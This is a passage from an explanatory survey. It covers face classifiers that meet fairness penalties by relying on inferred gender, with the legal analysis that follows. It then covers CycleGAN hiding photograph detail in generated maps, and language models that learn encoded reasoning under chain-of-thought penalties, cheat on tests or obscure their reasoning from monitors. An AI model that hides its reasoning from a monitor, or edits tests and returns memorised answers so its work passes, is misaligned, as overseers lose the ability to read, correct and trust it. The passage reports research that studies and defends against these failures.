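Since both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, F is one too:

F(x) = (w_f + a₁w_g)·z(x) + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂)

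Developers can therefore replace the two heads with a single head that makes the same decisions. The resulting network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, with no separate component for gender that an inspector could find.

Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ by searching a grid of values on validation data. In eight tasks with gender as the protected attribute, they required each method to cut the gap in positive rates by 80%. The merged network did so in all eight and was almost as accurate (within 0.8 points) as Lipton and colleagues' method, which uses separate thresholds based on each person's true gender. The squared penalty met the requirement in only one task. In the other seven, training didn't find a sufficiently equal network at any of the 12 penalty strengths.

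### Decisions that turn on apparent gender

Lohaus and colleagues next compared the merged network with networks trained under the penalty. For each penalised network, they looked for the values of a₁ and a₂ with which f + a₁g + a₂ best reproduced its decisions. They compared the remaining disagreement with that between networks retrained from different random seeds, because retraining alone also changes some decisions. On the attractiveness task, the formula matched a penalised network about as well as a retrained copy did. They also recovered the decisions of an unconstrained network, about as well as retraining one would, by subtracting a multiple of g and a constant from the penalised network's score. The match was worse in some other settings, for example when a ResNet50 predicted "young".

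They used this approximation to test whose outcome depends on the gender term. For each person in the test set, they kept the task score f(x) and replaced g(x) with the median value for the other gender. For the most equal networks on the attractiveness task, this swap changed the decision for up to 30% of people, compared with about 7% for simply retraining a network. For massaging, the swap changed up to 35% of decisions. The changes were systematic, helping people in one group and hurting those in the other. On the smiling task, the penalty had only reduced the gap from 15 to 10 points, and the swap changed too few decisions to support a conclusion.

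This is more direct evidence about reliance than a probe score, but the swap was made in the two-headed approximation, not the penalised network. Two models can agree on nearly all real photographs and still respond differently to a combination that never occurs, such as a woman's task score with a man's value of g. Lohaus and colleagues accept that the approximation can't show that any particular person would have received a different decision. They rely on the difference between 30% and 7%, which makes it likely that some people would have.

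The 30% measures how often the gender correction is decisive for people with a given task score. It doesn't measure how many decisions would change if a person's face looked like that of the other gender, because the task score could change too. With the thresholds from the example above, a woman with a task score of 0.5 gets a negative decision, and the swap makes it positive. But without a penalty, the network calls women attractive more often than men, so editing her photograph to look like a man's would probably lower her task score. If it fell to −1.5, the decision would stay negative. A test of the whole network would have to edit the faces, or remove the gender direction from the penalised network's own representation, and then count the changed decisions.

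In the face classifiers, the gap in outcomes shrank while gender became easier to recover, and the decisions probably depended on gender. The term *concealment* fits less well here than it did for adversarial training, because the penalty measured only the difference in outcomes, not whether the network represented gender. Using gender was an efficient way to reduce that difference.

Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same effect in the last layer of networks trained to have invariant representations. If that layer contains no information about gender, a weighted sum of its activations can't apply different thresholds to men and women. They didn't test this, and they leave open whether the earlier layers of such networks would recognise the group. The normalizing flows show one way that earlier layers can do so, since their encoder needs each person's group as an input. Adversarial training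 often leaves some information about the group in the last layer, so the argument applies only to the extent that training removes it.

### Disparate treatment in American and European law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, using a seemingly neutral practice that harms one group without justification. Withholding the attribute from a model was supposed to avoid disparate treatment, and equalising the outcomes was supposed to avoid disparate impact. The experiments cast doubt on that compromise. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. The merged network essentially applies different cutoffs according to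 inferred gender.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that the penalised networks are in the same position, because courts can infer disparate treatment from a pattern of decisions. A plaintiff can show that an employer systematically treated "similarly situated" people from another group better. Giving two people with similar task scores different decisions because of their apparent gender looks like such a pattern, even though the network inferred gender from a photograph instead of reading it from a form.

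Legal scholars disagree about when a fairness constraint amounts to treating races differently. In a 2017 article, Kroll and colleagues consider it safer to build non-discrimination into a model's design than to adjust scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this assumes nobody knows how the trained model reaches its decisions. Bent, by contrast, argues that using racial data in training together with any fairness constraint already shows an intention to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on the system, and that the case for finding different treatment is strongest when the unconstrained classifier has a large gap between groups and the developers enforce parity strictly.

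They also describe a possible defence. Any classifier can be rewritten as some other classifier plus a multiple of g, so the decomposition alone proves nothing. The decomposition matters only if people with the same task score f are similarly situated. If f was trained on biased labels, such as past managers' opinions of their staff, an employer could argue that equal scores don't mean equal merit.

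According to Lohaus and colleagues, European Union law gives more latitude to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) describe the limits of this latitude in *The Neutrality Fallacy*. EU law permits positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke*, it struck down a rule that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man's circumstances could still change the decision in his favour. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints would probably be unlawful if courts treated them as quotas. They also ask whether a court would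 consider candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.92 equally qualified, a question that any group-specific threshold raises.

They mainly argue that many of these interventions aren't positive action. Calling a correction preferential treatment assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral, which it may not have been if its labels were biased or its predictions were less accurate for one group. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as others. The institute judged that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze was obliged to act.

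### Using group membership openly

Lipton and colleagues conclude that developers should use group membership openly where the law allows it. Separate thresholds for each group preserve the order within it, and developers can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. Policymakers can also discuss a threshold more easily than a penalty strength. Lohaus and colleagues call for legal reform to permit such techniques explicitly. These arguments are about whether using the attribute is legitimate, and they don't contradict the evidence that the models use it.

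*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) turned the approach into a general software toolkit. Developers can give it the true groups or let a second classifier infer them, and for neural networks it merges the two heads as described above. It also handles other criteria, such as equal true-positive rates. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that estimating the attribute and then applying corrections designed for known groups generally fails to achieve parity. People assigned to the wrong group receive the wrong correction. OxonFair instead chooses the thresholds for the inferred groups by checking the outcomes for the true groups.

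OxonFair makes this check on data that the model didn't train on, which avoids another way that measures taken on training data can mislead. Delaney and colleagues used Fairlearn, an older toolkit, to constrain a decision tree on census income data to have equal true-positive rates across groups. The tree memorised its training data, so it made no errors there and the gap between groups was zero. On new data the gap was 8.8 percentage points. With OxonFair's thresholds it was 1.1 points, at the same accuracy of 81%. The gap on the training data was uninformative because the tree had memorised the examples, not because it had hidden anything.

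Fazelpour and Lipton object that knowing people's groups isn't enough to decide what to correct. In American higher education, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. Both differences violate demographic parity, so enforcing it would mean adjusting the thresholds until each disappeared. But how a difference arose determines whether correcting it is a remedy, and that history isn't in the outcome rates or the network's representation.

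## An image translator that stored photographs inside maps

In the cases so far, the information was inside a network, and researchers needed a probe to find it. CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style into another, put information into pictures that anyone could look at. Its developers trained it to produce realistic maps from photographs and to reconstruct each photograph from its map, but never to ignore a particular feature.

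### Two translators and two discriminators

In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) wanted to train models to translate images without matched examples. One task was to turn aerial photographs of the New York City area into street maps, and maps into photographs, using 1,096 training images.

CycleGAN trains four networks together. One translator turns photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Each translator is paired with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real images from translated ones, and is trained to produce images that its discriminator classifies as real. The map discriminator is the training adversary in this case.

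Realism alone isn't enough, because a translator could fool the discriminator with a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss. The system translates a photograph into a map, translates the map back, and compares the result with the original photograph pixel by pixel. It does the same starting from maps. The translators minimise

realism loss for maps + realism loss for photographs + 10 × cycle-consistency loss

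The second translator should then need a map with the right streets and buildings to recover the right photograph. When people saw a real map next to a translated one, they picked the translated one as real in 23% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the best of the four rival methods. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though photographs contain far more detail than maps. They didn't explain how this was possible.

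### Many photographs for one map

Suppose two photographs show the same building, once with black dots on its white roof and once without. A street map doesn't show roof dots, so both photographs should produce the same map. The second translator would then receive the same input both times and return the same photograph. Where the dots are, the correct brightness is 0 in one photograph and 1 in the other, so whatever value the translator outputs, its two errors add up to at least 1.

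If the two maps differ by a single grey level out of 256, the second translator can reconstruct both photographs correctly. The discriminator would have to detect that difference to reject the maps. The third encoder in the pneumonia example had the same advantage.

An image also has plenty of room for such differences. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Storing one bit in each would hold 24 kilobytes of data, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with those dimensions.

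### Dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, for 500 passes through the data. They then gave it a photograph from outside the training data, showing a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey on the generated map, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place. They saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

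Increasing the local contrast of the generated map revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. A real map didn't show this pattern after the same treatment.

To find out whether the second translator used the pattern, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the generated maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3 levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly the maximum damage. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did much less harm, so most of the information about the photograph must have been in the fine pattern and not in the visible map. (Researchers later ran corruption tests on the written reasoning of language models too.)

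The noise test doesn't rule out that the network is fragile and might produce nonsense for any unfamiliar input, whether or not the noise erased a message. In the next experiment, which addresses this problem, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in one photograph, and made a second version with the tree in a different place. They translated the original and both edited versions into maps, then subtracted the original's map from each of the other two. This left two faint differences, one per tree. When they added both differences to the original's map, the second translator produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. Altering the signal therefore changes the output in a specific and predictable way, which is strong evidence that the second translator relies on it.

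The signal wasn't a simple pixel-by-pixel code. The difference for one tree extended far beyond the tree's position, although the tree still appeared when the experimenters masked the distant pixels. Adding the same difference to a map of another place didn't reliably produce a tree.

The information was therefore recoverable, and the reconstruction depended on it, which clearly answers the second and third questions. The evidence on the first is indirect, because Chu and colleagues don't report how often the discriminator still detected the generated maps. The pattern did survive 500 passes of training against it, even though real maps lack the pattern and a good enough discriminator could have used it to identify the generated ones. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that this difference is hard for the discriminator to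 learn because it never sees a real and a generated image of the same content.

The system's maps were good enough to fool people in almost a quarter of trials. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) therefore overstates the case, at least for the maps, when it says the system hid a blueprint of the photograph instead of learning the intended translation. But the cycle-consistency loss stops enforcing a correct translation once the hidden signal is enough to reconstruct the original image. In one example from Bashkirova and colleagues, CycleGAN had to colour a street scene by type of object. It coloured a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, and still reconstructed the car perfectly.

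### A writer and a reader trained together

Chu and colleagues compare the signal to *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network produce a wrong output. They adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until the second translator produced a photograph of their choice. A change too faint to see was enough for virtually any starting map.

Cycle-consistency training has almost the same objective as an adversarial attack, since the first translator learns to make maps that cause the second to output a particular photograph. In an ordinary attack the target network is fixed or trained to resist, but here the second translator is trained towards the same goal as the first, so it learns to respond to ever fainter signals. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on.

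A toy model shows why the signal should become fainter and more fragile. The first translator marks a dot by changing a pixel by w, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second translator multiplies that change by r. A perfect reconstruction needs w × r = 1, and the discriminator favours a small w.

| Signal w | Amplification r | Error caused by noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
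| 0.03 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, noise of about 3 levels in 256 causes an error as large as the difference between black and white. The original loss doesn't discourage this sensitivity, because training never adds noise to the maps.

The difference in detail between photographs and maps can't be the whole cause. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in otherwise identical scenes, where each image has exactly one correct translation. The translations were again highly sensitive to noise. A hidden copy may be easier to learn than the correct translation.

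### A tester with no feature to look for

Unlike the testers in the earlier cases, the map discriminator was not trained to detect a protected attribute, and it had no labels for roof dots or trees. It penalised a detail only if the detail made the map look unlike a real one, while the cycle-consistency loss rewarded the system for keeping every detail. A model can therefore learn to hide a feature even when its developer isn't trying to remove anything.

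If the map contained no trace of the roof dots, the system could not reconstruct the photograph exactly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *StegoGAN* that when one kind of image contains things with no counterpart in the other, the system can restore them only by hiding them. To prevent this, developers have to stop requiring the system to restore these extra details, penalize hiding them, or provide another place to store them.

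### An open channel for the surplus

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to hold whatever the visible map leaves out. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) does something similar for photographs of shoes and line drawings of their edges. An extra network uses the photograph and the generated drawing to compute a code for what the drawing lacks, such as colour. The second translator receives both the drawing and the code. Another discriminator keeps the codes similar to random noise, so a user can later sample a random code and get a different shoe.

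They compared this with a version of CycleGAN that had a random input but no network to compute the code. From a real drawing, this version produced shoes in different colours as the random input varied, but from a drawing it had generated from a photograph, it produced the same shoe every time. The generated drawing evidently contained the colour, which the translator used instead of the random input. With the open channel, generated drawings led to varied shoes, and noise in the drawing did less damage to the reconstruction. That indicates less hiding, though the discriminator could still miss a small hidden signal alongside the code.

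Wu and colleagues also moved the surplus information into an open channel, this one inside the network. A small added network marks the internal features that have no counterpart in the other kind of image. The marked features go directly to the stage that restores the original, and only the unmarked ones go into the generated picture. Noise disrupts any signal hidden in that picture. On French maps, the marks covered 81% of the pixels in place names, which aerial photographs don't contain, but only about a quarter of the marked pixels belonged to place names. The paper's main measurements concern invented content, so they don't show how much hidden signal remained. In translated scans of healthy brains, a detector mistook 1.1 pixels per ten thousand for tumour, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN.

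### Noise and filters during training

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two ways to penalize hiding. The first adds noise to the translated image before passing it to the second translator. In the toy model, the error from noise is r times the noise, so a faint signal now raises the loss, while a strong one is easier for the discriminator to detect. The second is a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which.

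To measure how much the translator hid, the researchers replaced every colour in the translated image with the nearest colour a real map would use, which erases faint variations. The "clean-up gap" below is how much this raised the reconstruction error. The street scenes come from a video game.

| Data and training | Clean-up gap | Sensitivity to noise | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 22.6% |
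| Street scenes, with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Street scenes, with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 23.7% |
| Aerial photographs, CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 23.3% |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 12.3 | 222 | 24.2% |
| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235 | 24.1% |

Both methods reduced the gap and slightly improved the translations, but neither eliminated it. In three of the four comparisons, the modified runs also gave less weight to the cycle-consistency loss, which weakens the incentive to hide information. Only the noise run on aerial photographs used the same weights as plain CycleGAN. Its gap fell by 44%, but its sensitivity to noise fell by only 12%. One possible reason is that a network can spread a signal over many pixels, so that the noise averages out.

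Hidden signals can cancel the benefit of cycle-consistency training. In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) trained a network to label street scenes and added a cycle-consistency loss to improve its labels. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct areas, the network scored 0.8 points lower than an ordinary labelling network when no noise was added, but 4.9 points higher with noise.

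Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to make training data for a program that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. In an extreme case, the generated image showed one nucleus, but the second translator used it to restore almost the whole original drawing of many nuclei. A program trained on such pairs learns from labels for nuclei that aren't in the image. Filtering out the finest half of the detail before reconstruction raised the program's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, from 74% to 94%, while the share of real nuclei it found fell from 64% to 61%. A denoising network raised precision to 92%, but some restored drawings still contained nuclei missing from the image, so a better score doesn't prove that the hidden signal is gone. Training with noise seemed to remove the signal but made the results vary widely between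 runs.

Developers can also drop the requirement to restore the more detailed image, but Zhu and colleagues found that applying the cycle-consistency loss in only one direction often made training unstable.

### Image translators since CycleGAN

Utz and colleagues found the hidden signal in 2023 using the official CycleGAN code, and CycleGAN is still in use. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) calls it the most common choice for domain adaptation because it needs no paired images. A popular alternative, Contrastive Unpaired Translation, compares patches of the input and output instead of requiring the model to reconstruct the original, which removes this particular incentive to hide information.

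Other recent systems still demand both realistic output and accurate reconstruction. *CycleDiff* (2025) combines a diffusion model, the type used in many current image generators, with a discriminator and a cycle-consistency loss. *UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for both directions, so the same weights would hide detail and recover it. The network is still trained with discriminators and pixel-by-pixel reconstruction, partly on the same kind of aerial photographs and maps, so the incentive to hide surplus detail remains. Zhou, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier cycle-consistent models may hide unmatched information, but their comparison scores measure how closely the generated images resemble real ones, not whether the reconstruction depends on a faint signal. Adding faint noise to the generated maps, or saving them as JPEGs, would show whether the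 network hides detail in this way.

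## Language models penalised for words in their written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought can face the same two demands as a CycleGAN map, which has to satisfy a discriminator and carry enough detail for the second translator. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text so far, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does in long multiplication. If developers penalise some of the words, the model loses reward for writing them but may still need the information they carry.

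### A reward minus a penalty

Developers often train models to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the text of the higher-scoring attempts more likely. To discourage some kind of reasoning, developers can add a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and subtract a penalty for whatever it flags:

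reward = task reward − penalty

The task reward usually depends only on the final answer. Gradient reversal gives the encoder the direction in which to change each number to defeat the adversary. A language model penalised for words in its reasoning gets only a score, so it has to find a better-scoring text by chance among its attempts.

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) describe several ways in which such a penalty can fail. Counting success, there are four outcomes:

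1. The behaviour behind the flagged reasoning stops.
2. The text goes empty. The model writes nothing, or filler that doesn't help it.
3. The reasoning moves inside the network. The model still does the computation, but the particular words it writes no longer matter.
4. The reasoning continues in substitute symbols, and the model still depends on them.

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning in substitute symbols steganographic. *Encoded reasoning* is a more precise name, because the symbols are not disguised as ordinary text. Hiding a whole computation in text that seems to be about something else is a different and probably harder task. Skaf and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that a penalised behaviour could continue after the reasoning stopped mentioning it, and they wanted to know whether the model still used the remaining text to do the computation.

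### Multiplication with a growing list of forbidden strings

In the first task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, had to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789. The monitor was a program that searched the chain of thought for forbidden strings, all of them ways of writing "multiply".

When the list of forbidden strings contained only the usual symbol, the model switched to a word. When the researchers extended the list to seven strings, the model switched to another mathematical symbol. When they extended it to about 70 strings, using synonyms from a language model, the model being trained switched to a character that looks much like the original symbol but wasn't on the list. The three training runs took about 60, 80 and 110 minutes to converge, respectively.

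Each substitute already meant multiplication, so the model didn't have to invent a code. The symbol may also have mattered little to the calculation, since the partial results were in the digits, which the monitor never penalised. Skaf and colleagues didn't run a causal test on this task.

### Coin flips and an invented code

The second task used the same model and required a less obvious substitution. The prompt gives the starting side of a coin and, for each flip, whether it landed on the same side as before or a different one. The model must name the final side. The answer depends on whether the number of changes is odd or even (an exclusive-or of many bits), so one mistake along the way reverses it.

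The monitor penalised the names of the two sides, then shorter forms, and then their initials. The penalties started in stages, so that the model could learn the task first. The penalty was 1 − e^(−0.075n), where n is a weighted count of the forbidden strings. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Skaf and colleagues also subtracted 2 from the reward for responses of 30 tokens or fewer, to stop the model from avoiding the penalty by writing almost nothing.

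If open reasoning has an n of 10, the model's options are worth:

| What the model writes | Average task reward | Deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning in forbidden words | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Almost nothing, then a guess | 0.55 | 2 | −1.45 |
| Filler, then a guess | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Filler, with the answer computed inside the network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct reasoning in substitute symbols | 1 | 0 | 1 |

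Once n reaches 8, guessing after some filler earns a higher reward than reasoning openly. Without the length rule, guessing immediately would earn the same reward as guessing after filler. The reward design therefore influences which outcome appears, and the researchers deliberately discouraged empty text.

In the successful run, the model replaced the names of the sides with two letters that had no obvious connection to them. Other runs during development produced different pairs.

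Only one of the three random seeds in the main experiment converged to the high-reward solution within six hours, even after extensive tuning to keep the model trying varied text. Training was faster and more reliable when the prompt suggested a code, and it was also faster when the researchers mixed ready-made high-reward solutions into the training batches. They take this as weak evidence that current models have trouble discovering an arbitrary code on their own under current training methods. The experiment shows that reward-minus-penalty training can produce encoded reasoning, but three seeds are too few to establish how often it does.

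### Inserting a fixed symbol

The model might have computed its answers internally without using the new letters. To test this, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the chain of thought and let the model continue. In two conditions, they wrote a fixed letter from the model's code as the result of the first flip, whatever the correct result was. As a control, they wrote only the label for the first flip and let the model fill in the result. Each condition used 320 problems.

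| Start of the chain of thought | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 98% |
| Label for the first flip, no result | 98% |
| Label and the first letter of the code | 56% |
| Label and the second letter of the code | 55% |

The label did no harm, so the letters must have caused the drop. For any problem, one of the two letters is correct and the other is wrong. Average accuracy across the two was 55.5%, which fits a model that carried on from the wrong letter in almost 90% of cases. If the model had always carried on from the wrong letter, every later result would have been reversed and the average would have been about 50%. If the wrong letter had only made the model guess, accuracy would have been 98% with the correct letter and 50% with the wrong one, an average of 74%. Skaf and colleagues also read some of the continuations and found that the model treated the inserted letter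 as an earlier step in its reasoning.

Altering the symbol led to a predictable wrong answer and not just a worse one, which shows that the model's answer depended on the code. This is stronger evidence than the result of adding noise to CycleGAN's maps.

In the successful coin-flip run, the answer to all three questions is therefore yes, since the monitor stopped detecting the penalised reasoning, another reader could recover it, and the model's answer depended on it. But the monitor was about as weak as a tester can be, because it only matched strings, regardless of their meaning. A person could follow the multiplication at a glance and work out the coin code from a few lines. Skaf and colleagues chose such a monitor because it leaves no doubt about whether the model has evaded it, and because the substitutes are usually easy to interpret. They acknowledge that developers might use much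 more sophisticated monitors. The penalised words were also harmless stand-ins for language that a developer might want to remove.

### Names that the monitor never penalised

For the third task, Skaf and colleagues trained GenPRM-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about what characters in short stories knew or believed, such as the room where one character thinks another will look for a briefcase. The monitor penalised the model for using the characters' names in its chain of thought. The test stories included names that never appeared in training, so the researchers could check whether the model had memorised particular substitutes or learned to replace names in general.

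Early runs again produced meaningless text. The researchers had added the task score to the score for avoiding names, and the model ignored the question and wrote random words that weren't names. They switched to the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either score is low.

The prompt also influenced the substitutes. An early version asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write the characters' names in lower case too, which the monitor didn't match. The researchers then removed the formatting instruction to see what the penalty would produce by itself.

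In the final experiment, the model soon wrote fewer names in both the training and the test stories. References that the researchers judged to be encoded became more common in both almost as soon as the penalty began. These references included nicknames, initials, general nouns, other people's names, altered spelling or punctuation, and text in another language. Skaf and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general way to encode and decode names.

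The task score dipped as the model almost entirely stopped writing names, then recovered. The paper attributes the recovery to the growth of the encoding. But the model later went back to writing an intermediate number of names openly, which may explain part of the recovery. A similar dip and recovery may be a useful warning sign in other training runs.

The model clearly avoided new names too. The evidence that its substitutes worked as a code is weaker than in the coin-flip task, because the researchers labelled them by hand and didn't alter them to see whether the answers changed. Some of the sample texts look more like confusion than encoding. In one, the model treats a name in the question as a typing error and answers about a different character. In another, it mistakes a story's topic for a person's name. The model could already do the task fairly well before training, and some questions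 needed only a yes or a no, so a steady score doesn't show that it tracked every character.

### Penalties on the behaviour itself

In all three tasks, the penalised words helped the model produce an answer that training still rewarded, so it had no incentive to stop solving the problem. Two experiments from 2026 penalised cheating itself, and cheating became much rarer in both.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles, each in two program files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. The model could solve the puzzle, or edit the test or the puzzle's numbers so that a wrong solution passed. Such edits are reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement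 learning, Qwen cheated on 96% of the puzzles.

They then reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In this setting, a cheat always involves changing a file in a forbidden way, so a program can detect it by comparing the files before and after, however the model words its chain of thought. All three penalties cut cheating to below 20%, with larger penalties cutting it more, and the share of puzzles the model really solved recovered. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, larger penalties reduced cheating among the solutions that passed the visible tests from 38% to 15%. Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero.

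The cheating in this experiment was overt and took a single turn. Khalifa and colleagues say their setup doesn't cover cheating that a model spreads over many steps or hides in its reasoning.

A file comparison is not always enough, because a program can also cheat by returning memorised answers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a small classifier to recognise many kinds of cheating from a model's internal states while it writes code. The training labels covered attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded. They then used the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, as a penalty in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. A solution that passed the visible tests earned 1, minus λ times the score. A separate language model judged which of the passing solutions were cheats. In one of the training setups, the results were:

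| Penalty strength λ | Cheats among passing solutions | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The weak penalty failed because a cheat that the classifier flags with full confidence still receives a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure receives about 0. At a penalty strength of 10, the same cheat receives −9. Across all the setups with a penalty strength of 2 or 10, cheats made up 1–5% of passing solutions, compared with 82–91% without a penalty.

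The classifier also remained accurate as the model changed, whereas the adversaries in the tweet experiments kept training alongside the encoder and still missed information that a new attacker could find. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning never passed the classifier's gradient back to the model. Another is that the model had an honest alternative that earned more reward than cheating and getting caught.

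Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the words in the code. Cheating fell at first but then returned, and the word-based classifier missed nearly all of it. The internal-state classifier, which wasn't used in that training run, still detected most of the cheating. So a strong penalty isn't enough to prevent cheating if the model can avoid it by changing superficial features of its output.

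These results come from one model and at most 360 training steps, with prompts that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. The judge could also have missed some cheats, but the share of attempts that passed honestly and also passed a set of hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%, which suggests real improvement.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that discovers unwanted patterns during training and updates the penalties to match. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the system suppressed patterns that otherwise spread to most responses. Without the penalties, some of these patterns also spread to the models' reasoning, which the reward never scored.

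### Less informative reasoning without a penalty

Rewards for answers can also change a model's reasoning, so unreadable reasoning doesn't prove that someone penalised it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* says researchers worry that changes in training procedures and data, or further scaling, could make reasoning less useful to a monitor.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models only for correct answers. To measure how much a model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability given the full reasoning. If the probability was the same wherever they cut it off, the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. They also asked a second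 model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. If it gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as self-contained.

In the main experiment, the model came to use its reasoning less on 19 of 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less self-contained on 17. Many of these tasks may not have needed written reasoning. Where both measures were low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it with written reasoning. This resembles the outcome in which the text becomes empty, but here nobody had penalised the text, and the model had no forbidden reasoning to hide.

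Yu and colleagues reversed the decline by adding rewards for reasoning that the model used and that the second model could follow. Accuracy stayed about the same. So scoring the chain of thought doesn't always make it less informative. The effect depends on what the score rewards. Their second measure is lenient, though, because reasoning can leave out steps and still point to the answer.

Larger models show related problems. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all open models trained to reason, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were noticeably more legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) asked weaker models to finish tasks using incomplete reasoning from 12 models, and found that the reasoning of the highest-performing models was among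 the least helpful. Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training caused these problems.

A wrong reward can also make a model's written reasoning diverge from its behaviour. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the intended goal. One reward favoured responses that exceeded a word limit, another favoured choosing Gemini's responses over Claude's when people had liked both equally, and a third favoured programs that passed some tests but failed others. No monitor influenced the training.

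The models learned to do what the reward favoured in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. When they did so, a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the response could be three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words.

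Yan and Hewitt then gave the reasoning to the original, untrained model and let it write the response. In the word-limit task, reasoning that never mentioned exceeding the limit led to overlong responses about as often as reasoning that openly stated that aim. The reasoning that didn't mention it listed many topics, and covering them took too many words. A chain of thought can therefore lead a model to a behaviour without mentioning it, even when training has given the model no reason to avoid the subject.

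To make the reasoning more informative, the researchers had another language model compare responses with high and low rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then retrained the models with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts, so that the models learned to mention what the reward actually favoured even without the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of cases, up from 18%. The behaviour itself fell only from 87% to 79% of responses, so the main gain was that the reasoning made it easier to detect. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, most often when the task was to compare two responses.

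## Whether language models can hide a whole computation in ordinary text

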